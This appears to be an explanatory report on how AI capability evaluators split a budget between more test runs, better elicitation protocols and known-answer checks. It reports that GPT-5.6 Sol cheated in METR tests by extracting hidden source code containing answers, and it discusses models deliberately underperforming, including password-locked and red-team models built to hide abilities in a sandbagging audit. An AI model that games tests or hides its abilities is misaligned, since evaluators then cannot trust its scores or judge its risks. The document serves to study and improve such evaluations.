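# Splitting an AI evaluation budget between testing the model and testing the elicitation methods

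## What are the two uncertainties, and what does an evaluation budget buy?

AI capability evaluations test what a trained AI model can do. Developers, government institutes and independent organisations run them on new models, often before release, with special attention to abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone build a biological weapon. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful activity, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer takes some agreed step, such as withholding it or halting its training until someone has dealt with the risk.

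The largest decisions that depend on evaluation results are whether to release a model and whether to train it further. Developers also use the results to choose safeguards, decide who gets access, and check whether a model meets the danger thresholds in their own safety policies. For example, METR (2026), a research nonprofit that tests frontier models, judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's policy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models partly to improve the government's understanding of the risks.

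A model that fails every task in a suite of hacking tests may be unable to hack. It may also have the ability, but the testers failed to bring it out because the prompt was unclear, a tool was broken or the run stopped too early. The score is zero either way, but a developer would act very differently depending on which explanation they knew to be true.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports results on "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that the institute built and that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. No model finished it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens (the word-sized fragments of text that models read and write). With a limit of 10 million, every model would have failed, and the test would have missed that some were able to finish.

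An evaluator with a fixed budget has to find out both what the model can do and how much to trust the testing method, and money spent on one can't be spent on the other.

### Terms and notation

Elicitation means getting a trained model to show what it can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the common techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, tools such as a command line, generating several answers and picking the best, and placing the model in a scaffold. A scaffold, also called a harness, is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop of actions. Fine-tuning, a short period of further training on chosen examples, also counts as elicitation.

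An elicitation protocol is a way of running a model on tasks that fixes the prompts, tools, scaffold, token budget, number of attempts and any feedback the model receives. The definition includes all of these because they can change scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) held the scaffold fixed and found that scores changed with both the token budget and the feedback, by amounts that differed greatly between benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim without its elicitation setup is really a claim about a testing configuration.

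| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| e | An elicitation protocol |
| θ(e) | The model's true performance under protocol e: its average score over unlimited runs |
| θ* | Reachable capability: the highest θ(e) over all protocols open to a stated class of users with stated resources |
| θ* − θ(e) | The elicitation gap |
| y | The observed score, equal to θ(e) plus sampling noise |
| d | The detection rate: the probability that a testing campaign reveals a capability the model has |

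The value of θ* depends on the class of users. Someone with a chat window can try clever prompts, while a group that has stolen the model's weights can fine-tune it. So one model has several values of θ*, and the same test score can be close to one and far below another. In its guidelines for capability elicitation, METR (2024) aims at the capabilities that people could plausibly reach with a moderate amount of enhancement after training. It gives theft, open release and modification by the developer's own staff as reasons for not testing the model exactly as it stands. θ* can also rise while the model stays the same, for example when the price of a token falls and more users can afford long runs.

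The gap can even be negative, with θ(e) exceeding θ*, when testers have resources that the users in question lack, such as fine-tuning access or a version of the model without safety training. In a test of misuse, overestimating what those users can do is safer than underestimating it.

With these terms the two uncertainties are easy to state. Model uncertainty is uncertainty about the AI model under test: whether it can write a working exploit, say, and how often. (Statisticians use the same phrase for doubt about which statistical model to apply, which is a separate matter.) Elicitation uncertainty is uncertainty about the size of the elicitation gap and about how reliably a protocol reveals a capability that is present. The notation ties them together:

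θ* = y − sampling noise + elicitation gap

The evaluator observes only y. The spread between repeated runs shows how large the noise is likely to be, but it gives much weaker evidence about the gap. AISI points out that a success curve still climbing when the tokens run out suggests that more tokens would bring more successes. A flat curve is harder to interpret. McFadyen and colleagues note that a timeout, a cap on the number of turns or poor handling of long contexts can flatten a curve just as a real limit of the model would. In some cases the evaluator cannot tell the two uncertainties apart.

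### Why a success proves more than a failure

If a model finds and exploits a vulnerability under some protocol, it can do at least that much, and any user who can copy the protocol can get the same result. In symbols, θ* ≥ θ(e) for every protocol e open to the users in question. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the elicitation was as good as it could be. An early case it cites is GPT-4 Turbo, whose success rate on one kind of software vulnerability rose from 5% to 71% when another team gave it a new scaffold.

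If a model fails all of 300 independent runs, standard statistics put θ(e), its performance under the one protocol used, below about 1% with 95% confidence. Even 3,000 failures under that protocol would put no limit on θ*. The strength of a failure as evidence depends on the detection rate d. If a campaign would reveal the capability in only half of the models that have it, half of the dangerous models will pass.

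This view has become fairly common. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that providers should publish their capability results as lower bounds, along with the elicitation conditions.

A success sets a floor on a model's capability only if it is genuine. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR measures models by their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR treated neither figure as a robust measurement, and relied on other benchmark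 scores and the general trend when it judged the model to be below the Critical threshold. Luck can also set that floor too high, which is why McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two independent runs solved it.

When tests find no dangerous abilities, Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception in principle for misuse. If testers are better than the attackers at drawing out such abilities and still find nothing, the attackers will probably find nothing either. This gives an upper bound on θ* for a stated class of users, which is why θ* is defined that way. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this condition, especially when the attackers are states. They also hold that the argument does not apply to a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had drawn out, or might deliberately underperform in tests.

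### More runs, a better protocol, or a check on the protocol

Evaluators can spend the next part of a budget in three ways, and the bills can look much alike.

Evaluators can spend the budget on more runs under the present protocol. This reduces sampling noise and therefore model uncertainty, but only about θ(e). Suppose, for illustration, that a model has θ* = 50% and θ(e) = 20%. A typical 95% interval runs from about 12% to 28% after 100 independent runs, and from about 16% to 24% after 400. The extra runs make the evaluator more certain of a figure that is 30 points too low. Returns also diminish quickly. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested a rule that ends sampling once an estimate is precise enough. Across nine trial settings, the rule removed between 57% and 97% of the planned runs and left the overall conclusions equivalent. It is deliberately slower to stop when a model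 almost never succeeds, because a rare success matters most in that case.

A better protocol narrows the gap itself. If a new scaffold raises performance in the invented example from 20% to 40%, the remaining gap falls from 30 points to 10, and the lower bound on the model's capability rises. The improvement also shows that the old protocol's gap was at least 20 points, but not how large the remaining gap is.

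METR's guidelines suggest directing this work by reading through the model's failures and sorting them. "Spurious" failures have an easy general fix. Examples are a bug that cuts off the task instructions, an ethical refusal, or an answer submitted unchecked with most of the tokens unused. Evaluators fix these and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Evaluators let them stand after a good-faith attempt to fix such failures on a separate set of practice tasks. The guidelines also describe trade-offs, in which a fix helps on one task but may hurt on others. Sorting failures takes judgement, and METR warns elsewhere that wrongly treating them as spurious leads to overestimating the model's capabilities. METR also said in 2024 that it had not confirmed by experiment that the categories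 behave as described.

The remaining option is to check the protocol. In a known-answer test, the organisers take a model whose hidden capability they know, such as one trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, and see whether the elicitation method recovers the ability without the password. METR's guidelines recommend such a test, along with a full run of the procedure on a familiar reference model and, ideally, an attempt by another team to beat the final score. None of this necessarily changes the score of the model under test. If a method recovers the hidden ability in six trials out of ten, the gap on the new model is as wide as before, but the evaluator now has a rough estimate of d and knows to treat a score of zero with suspicion. Of the options, this one addresses elicitation uncertainty most directly. Relying on the developer's word takes less effort but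 provides weaker evidence. METR, for example, based its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation.

The first two uses of the budget are easy to confuse because both consume tokens. Averaging five runs of a task gives a more precise estimate of θ(e). Giving credit for the best of five attempts is a different protocol, with a higher θ(e). Raising the token limit per run also changes the protocol, even if every prompt stays the same.

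### What the budget consists of

Token costs are the best-documented part of an evaluation budget, and they vary enormously. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report 21,730 runs of AI agents across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, at several hundred dollars for a single agent configuration. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that a single run of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, can cost up to $2,829 on a frontier model. It also cites a $22,000 comparison of agent configurations in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold. The number of runs a budget covers therefore depends on the choice of protocol.

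Long tasks raise the cost further. McFadyen and colleagues capped each run of The Last Ones at 100 million tokens and ran each model five times, so testing one model on this task can use up to 500 million tokens, a fifth of the 2.5 billion in all of Kapoor and Stroebl's logs. According to AISI, a cap that is too low understates what the model can do, and one that is too high wastes money on tokens that add nothing to the estimate.

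These figures cover the cost of running models, but not the cost of people's work. People have to build the tasks, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that good benchmarks for security skills are becoming prohibitively expensive as the tests grow. Engineers write scaffolds, fix bugs and read transcripts. METR's guidelines call for them to review every test run that fell short of the best score and describe why. Evaluators also need experts when no program can check an answer. Physicians designed the scoring rubrics for HealthBench, a medical benchmark, although McFadyen and colleagues used a language model to apply them.

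The last item is time with the model before release, which outside testers cannot simply buy. Some of them told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days where they used to get weeks. Of the three purchases, more runs and most protocol improvements need the new model itself, but evaluators can do much of the checking beforehand on older models. The result may not carry over to the new model, though. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones do, so a protocol that left only a small gap on last year's model may leave a larger one on this year's.

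## How much do results change with elicitation effort?

The size of the elicitation gap determines how much of the budget should go to testing elicitation methods. Researchers have reported both large and negligible gaps, in one case for the same model.

### Larger token budgets

The June 2026 AISI study by McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of giving models far more inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted the same tasks with the same simple scaffold. The tasks came from five benchmarks: TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam or HLE (specialist questions from many academic fields) and HealthBench. The researchers added earlier AISI data on two cyber benchmarks, for a total of 12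 models and seven benchmarks.

Each run in the main experiment had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, which the researchers said was one to three orders of magnitude above the usual defaults. When a run's history grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended early if a second model judged three or more consecutive answers to be equivalent. In one condition, the model learned after each submission whether it was right (on HealthBench, how many points it had scored). In the other, it learned only that its answer had been saved. Each model ran every task five times in each condition.

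| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
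| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets. Some published evaluations already allow about 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench, so the study raised the budget there by little more than a third, and 1.3 points is a large gain for such a small increase. The resulting figure of 9.2 points per tenfold step is rough because the increase was so small. AISI also reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Most of that gain evidently lies below the upper end of the typical range, so an evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens misses a large gain on these benchmarks, while stopping at 7 or 16 million misses only a small one.

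The FrontierMath figure may be unreliable. The researchers used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. They also note that newer models may have seen some of the public problems in training.

### Repeated attempts and feedback

Letting a model submit more than once improved results on all five main benchmarks. The average gain from the first submission to the best level reached was 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on TerminalBench, a little over 14 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, and 17.3 on HLE. Reaching 90% of the gain took three or four submissions on three of the benchmarks and 12 or 13 on HLE.

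Telling the model whether it was right helped most on HLE, where repeated submission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. It helped less on SWE-Bench Pro and had no statistically significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

These gains depend on a generous scoring rule that gave a run credit if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model had no way to tell which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The generous rule suits an attacker who can see at once whether an exploit works, but it overstates the capability available to a patient with a medical question, who can't pick out the best of several answers.

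The researchers also compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, using the same total number of tokens and counting a task as solved if any run solved it. Splitting the budget added 2.8 points on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, 6.3 on TerminalBench, 18.9 on HLE and 28.3 on HealthBench. Part of the HealthBench gain may come from noisy scoring by the judge model, since crediting the best of ten attempts gives mediocre answers ten chances to be scored too high.

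### The slope at the budget cap

To check whether a curve was still climbing when the tokens ran out, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g_cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] ÷ log₁₀ 2

y(cap) is the score at the full budget, and y(cap/2) is the score at half of it. Dividing by log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.30, converts the gain from one doubling into the gain from a tenfold increase at the same pace. If a score rises from 60.0% at 5 million tokens to 60.6% at 10 million, the slope is about 2 points per tenfold increase. The researchers call growth weak when the slope is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

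The threshold is so low that a few runs can decide whether a curve counts as flat. On FrontierMath, a model makes 60 runs in one feedback condition, and a single run that first succeeds in the second half of its budget produces a slope of about 5.5. A curve therefore counts as flat only if no run succeeded late. Zero successes in 60 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate of almost 5%, and the five runs at each problem are not fully independent. On SWE-Bench Pro, with 500 runs, one late success leaves a curve below the threshold and two put it above.

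By this measure, all six models were still improving at the cap on TerminalBench, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks (71 short hacking exercises) and three of five on The Last Ones. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the typical 16,000 tokens. Results were mixed on FrontierMath, HLE and SWE-Bench Pro.

A curve can be flat because the model has reached the limit of its ability or because it has little of the task left to complete. On The Last Ones, two models had flat curves, and the researchers suggest a different reason for each. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model in that group, seems to have reached that limit at a low score, while Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the attack.

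A curve can also go flat because the runs have stopped. In the condition without feedback, between 92% and 100% of runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the model kept repeating its answer. On HealthBench, no run in that condition used up its 10 million tokens. The right-hand part of such a curve is weak evidence of what a model would do with 10 million tokens, because hardly any runs used that many. A scaffold that pushed the model towards new approaches might have kept the curve rising.

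On HealthBench, the gain also depended on the kind of elicitation effort. Longer runs added 0.3 points, while ten separate attempts added 28, though scoring noise may have inflated the second figure. McFadyen and colleagues therefore describe weak growth as a property of their protocol. They list a real limit of knowledge, a saturated judge and an unsuitable scaffold as possible explanations for the weak growth on HealthBench.

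### Newer models under an old budget

The extra benefit that newer models get from a large token budget varies by benchmark. On FrontierMath, the two oldest of the six models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models tended to improve more steeply with extra tokens once they had begun to succeed. The rank correlation between release order and steepness was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on HLE and HealthBench. Each correlation outside the capture-the-flag tasks is based on six models.

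AISI found that in cyber and software tasks, the number of tokens needed for a success rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones the newest models are only beginning to solve.

AISI estimates the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, this estimate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. The longest task in AISI's suite was 12 hours when AISI described it in May 2026, so the 14-hour estimate appears to be longer than any task the models attempted. Progress also looks faster with the larger budget, where the trend for models from the past year is about 60% steeper. The Decoder's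 *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports a doubling every 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens, compared with every 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular, reports that models from around November 2025 onward made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the field normally allows. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, so each further point took more tokens than the last. The post says the pattern may not extend to all software engineering, and cites METR's results as a reason for doubt.

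Extra attempts follow a different pattern from longer runs. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on all five main benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget into ten runs. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split. An evaluator who chose many short attempts because they worked well for older models would be using the wrong protocol for these models.

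### The claim of five to twenty times more training compute

AISI's guidance on elicitation experiments describes the gains from elicitation as comparable to multiplying training compute by five to twenty. The figures come from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which reviews techniques for improving a model after its initial training.

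The review compared improvements using the compute-equivalent gain, because five points on a mathematics test and five points on a reading test are not the same improvement. If a technique raises a model trained with an amount of compute C to a new score, and a model would need an estimated training compute of C′ to reach that score without the technique, the gain is C′/C. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) wrote 100 candidate answers to each mathematics problem, and a specially trained checker chose among them. This system beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was above 26.

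Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. The gains varied far more than AISI's wording suggests, which treats these two thresholds as the ends of a range. Toolformer, a model that learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, had a gain above 20 on factual and mathematical questions but showed no significant improvement in translation, even though its tools included a translator. Training models to follow instructions gave a gain above 3,900 on instruction-following and none on many standard language tests.

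The researchers ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. They noted that the original papers may have chosen benchmarks that flattered their techniques, and that a large gain can mean only that extra training compute barely raises scores on that benchmark. The measure also fails where the bare model can't do the task at all, as with many agent tasks. This is a serious gap for safety testing, because testers often need to know whether a scaffold lets a model do something it couldn't do before.

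The estimates are also old. They come from models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, often compared with a version that had received little further training. Instruction training was already standard when the review appeared, so the models developers now give evaluators include that gain, and evaluators can't get it again.

METR (2024) measured separately how much the developer's further training and the evaluator's elicitation work improved agents based on GPT-4. It ran the agents on 195 tasks, mostly unrelated to dangerous capabilities. With a basic scaffold, the raw model solved 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, solved 30%. This gain was about as large as the gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better tools, better prompts and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at every step. The score rose to 38%, but the increase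 was not statistically significant.

METR tentatively concluded that large further gains are hard to get once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent. It said its estimates could be wrong in either direction. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably exaggerated OpenAI's share of the gains. It also lacked full access to the weights, and more thorough fine-tuning might have increased METR's share. The agents in that experiment stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, a hundredth of what AISI's cyber agents now use.

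### Scaffold comparisons

Later comparisons of scaffolds have produced very different results. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested three scaffolds with five models on questions from the GAIA benchmark. Changing only the scaffold changed one model's accuracy by up to 28 points. Starace had preregistered a prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold.

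The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the collection of agent runs by Kapoor and Stroebl, shows still larger differences. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a small set of the leaderboard's software repair tasks with one scaffold and 34% with another. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12% after the same switch.

Other studies found that changing the scaffold had little or no effect on performance. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking work, compared three open-source scaffolds with two models. The choice of scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a substantial one on running time and cost. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Anthropic's and OpenAI's own products did no better than METR's default scaffolds, at least for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. However, *AgencyBench* (2026)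 reports that Opus 4.5 improved by 20.5% when run with Anthropic's own software kit instead of the benchmark's general scaffold.

The two results for Opus 4.5 are compatible, because the gap between two scaffolds depends as much on the weaker one as on the stronger one. METR had refined its defaults over years of use, so Anthropic's software may have had little to add. The *AgencyBench* comparison used a general scaffold and only ten scenarios. A drop from 68% to 34% shows how much an evaluator can lose with a poorly suited scaffold, not that improving a good one would gain another 34 points. For recent Claude and Gemini models on software tasks, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) finds that developers' own scores exceed those from the best open-source scaffolds by only 2% to 4%. The same survey finds that complexity doesn't predict effectiveness, and that a minimal scaffold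 with well-chosen tools can nearly match an elaborate one.

In small comparisons, noise can be mistaken for a scaffold effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks by up to 27 points. There were 15 tasks, so 27 points is a difference of four tasks, and the noise in a single trial was about two tasks.

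*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves while leaving its overall score much the same. The paper also measured how closely the rankings of models agree across scaffolds. Agreement (higher is closer) was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, although the second estimate is very uncertain. For a dangerous-capability test, a scaffold that helps the model solve one crucial task but makes it fail two harmless ones may be more informative, despite the lower score.

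All these comparisons leave the model's weights alone, so they can't indicate what fine-tuning would add.

### Why one correction factor does not carry over

The gap varies too much to measure once and add to every later score. Adding twelve points would be about right, on average, for FrontierMath at its typical budget but far too much for HealthBench. A correction measured on older models would be too small for newer ones on cyber tasks, and a correction for many short attempts would be too large. Even the sign can change. In *AgencyBench*, OpenAI's software kit raised GPT-5.2's score by 1.3% and lowered that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by 12.8%.

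An evaluator therefore has to measure the gap again for new models and new kinds of task, but some parts of it are much cheaper to measure than others. Measuring the effect of the token budget costs little extra, because one long run also gives the result at every lower limit if the software records when each success came. METR plotted results at lower limits from finished runs in its 2024 experiment. This worked because the agents didn't know their limit and so couldn't pace themselves. AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 each on average with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, five runs of each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

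Comparing scaffolds requires a separate set of runs for each scaffold, plus engineers' time to build and repair them. It makes sense to start with the tasks where a success would change the decision.

Irregular proposes choosing the token limit by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the limit is too low for most runs to succeed, falls as the limit rises, and climbs again once the extra tokens go mainly to runs that have already gone wrong. The limit with the lowest cost per success suits an evaluator who wants the most successes per dollar. It can be too low for a safety test, because an attacker who needs to break into a system only once may be willing to pay for many more tokens.

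## How can the reliability of an elicitation method be measured?

Evaluators have no agreed way to quantify elicitation effort. They can report hours, tokens and dollars, but these figures don't measure how well a method works. A team that works for a month with an unsuitable scaffold may find less than one that works for a day with a good one. To judge a method, evaluators need something to compare its results with. They can plant an ability in a model and check whether the method finds it, hold back some tasks, bring in a second team, or wait to see what other people get the model to do after release.

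### Known-answer tests

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced password-locked models, the usual subjects of known-answer tests, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained each one to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained the password and a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password is what testers should be able to recover without it, a target they don't have in an ordinary evaluation.

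One way to express the result is as a recovery fraction:

r = (elicited score − locked score) ÷ (password score − locked score)

Suppose a locked model solves 30% of tasks without the password and 70% with it. A method that raises the score to 62% has recovered 32 of the 40 hidden percentage points, so r is 80%. To turn several such trials into a detection rate, the organisers must decide beforehand how much recovery counts as a success. In a safety test, a score above the danger threshold may be enough, even if part of the ability stays hidden.

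Greenblatt and colleagues mainly tested fine-tuning. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Poor demonstrations worked less well. When the demonstrations came from a small model, Llama 7B, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their score with the password. An evaluator without expert demonstrations can therefore fine-tune a model and still fail to recover much of the hidden performance.

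Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations because it rewards the model's own correct answers. It recovered most of the ability to write and criticise code, but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

*The Elicitation Game* compared fine-tuning with two lighter methods: prompting and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it answers. It tested them on ordinary password-locked models and on a new, tougher kind made by circuit-breaking. Circuit-breaking trains the model's internal representations, as well as its output, to differ when the password is missing (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, 2026).

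On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model, while steering failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. An evaluator who had tested prompting only on multiple-choice questions would have thought it reliable, then missed the circuit-broken models' hidden coding ability. A detection rate therefore applies only to a particular method on a particular kind of task. *The Elicitation Game* also found signs that combining techniques helps, and recommends fine-tuning wherever testers have the necessary access.

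A fair trial must not use the password, even indirectly, because an evaluator who has it doesn't need an elicitation method. The 2026 work on attention heads (components that pass information between parts of a text) compares a locked model with an unlocked one to find the heads involved in hiding an ability. To unlock the model without the password, the researchers write the beginning of its answer themselves, which recovers part of the ability without any training.

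Greenblatt and colleagues built the locks themselves, so they knew that every model had one. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a blind test with researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. A red team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities. It gave odd habits, such as switching languages, to two of the other three to mislead the testers. A blue team of three or four people then had to find the two that hid abilities. It had 160 person-hours in which it could not train any of the models, and another 80 in which it could.

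In the first phase, the blue team classified one model in five correctly. It was confident that only a model called Cedar was fit for deployment, but Cedar was hiding abilities on several benchmarks. In the second phase, the team trained Cedar on a single correct demonstration, and its scores rose sharply. The team ran out of time before it could train any model on a hacking demonstration. In an analysis after the game, the same technique fully recovered the hacking ability of Oak, the other locked model.

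The technique therefore worked on both models, while the campaign recovered one of them. The detection rate d describes a campaign, so it has to account for the deadline and the team's choice of what to try first.

Training on demonstrations of tasks where the model was not hiding anything did not work. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly found that training on one locked subject usually unlocked others, but training on an unlocked subject did little. To elicit a dangerous capability, someone may therefore have to write a correct demonstration of the dangerous task.

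Training also raised the scores of some models that were not hiding anything. The blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly in the second phase, partly because of this and partly because it lacked time. Such a rise is misleading evidence that a model is hiding something, but the higher score is the better measure of what the model can do, provided the training did not teach it the skill.

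### From recoveries to a detection rate

Suppose a campaign recovers the hidden ability in k of n known-answer tests. If the tests are independent and each has the same unknown chance d of success, the probability of this result is proportional to dᵏ(1 − d)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If an evaluator initially treats every value of d between 0 and 1 as equally likely, their distribution for d after the tests is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). Its mean, (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2), is also the evaluator's probability of success in the next comparable test.

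| Recoveries | Mean estimate of d | d is above this value with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 50% | 14% |
| 2 of 2 | 75% | 37% |
| 6 of 10 | 58% | 35% |
| 10 of 10 | 92% | 76% |
| 18 of 20 | 86% | 73% |
| 20 of 20 | 95% | 87% |

The first two rows correspond to the two ways of counting the final game. Taylor and colleagues say that one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice round, are too few to estimate detection rates. Both locked models in the final game also came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so they provide less information than two independent trials would.

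With so few trials, the starting assumption matters as much as the data. Treating all values of d as equally likely gives the same mean as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the results. A sceptic who adds one success and three failures would put d at 50% after two recoveries out of two, instead of 75%. After 20 out of 20, the same sceptic would put d at 88%, much closer to the 95% in the table.

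High confidence takes many trials. An evaluator who starts from the neutral assumption needs 58 recoveries without a miss to be 95% sure that d is above 95%. The blue team in the final game spent 240 hours on five models, or 48 hours each. At that pace, 58 trials would take about 2,800 person-hours. Trials of a scripted method, such as fine-tuning on a fixed set of demonstrations, need far less labour, but they don't test the team's judgement about when to use the technique.

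### Held-out tasks and sorted failures

Known-answer tests use a substitute for the model the evaluator cares about. METR's elicitation guidelines include a check on the model itself, with one set of tasks for developing the protocol and another for the final test. The team works on the first set until it has fixed every spurious (easily fixable) failure and dealt with all the major kinds of failure, or with the five most important kinds if new ones keep appearing. It then runs the test set, where it may still fix spurious failures but must not fix "real" ones.

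A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the team has tailored the protocol to the tasks it practised on. The share of test-set failures that are spurious shows how much easily recovered performance the protocol still misses. If a model solves 20 of 50 test tasks and nine of the 30 failures are spurious, its score lies between 40%, counting those nine as failures, and 58%, counting them all as successes.

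The guidelines give some practical signs that a failure is spurious. An attentive person without expertise in the field can spot and correct it, and the model repeatedly errs in the same direction, for example by assuming that tasks are easier than they are. A low success rate on easy tasks may indicate a problem with the elicitation as a whole. Scores that vary widely between runs of the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point scale, can also indicate this, although the task itself may be the cause.

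METR published its guidelines in March 2024, and its resources page still labels them version 0.1. It hoped that a small, experienced team could complete the process within a month, and warned that finding and fixing failures takes a lot of labour.

When METR later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it read through failed runs by an earlier version of the model and identified seven tasks that were broken or unclear. Excluding them raised the model's estimated time horizon by 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by about the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. METR called the procedure highly biased because it examined only failures. Such a review misses false successes, which faulty tasks can also produce.

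Holding back tasks reveals overfitting but not what the protocol lacks. If the scaffold is missing a tool that the model needs, the score will be too low on both the development tasks and the held-out tasks, and the small difference between the two scores will look reassuring.

Sorting can also go wrong when a model with a hidden ability makes ordinary-looking mistakes. In one example from Taylor and colleagues, Cedar had to count the musical instruments in a list. It answered 8 without the password and 11, the correct number, with it. The wrong answer was close to the one given by the small model Cedar had learned to imitate. A reviewer following METR's guidelines would probably class it as a real failure of reasoning and not try to fix it.

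### Two teams on the same model

In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that they don't expect another team to improve much on their result. The obvious way to check this is to have another team try to improve on it.

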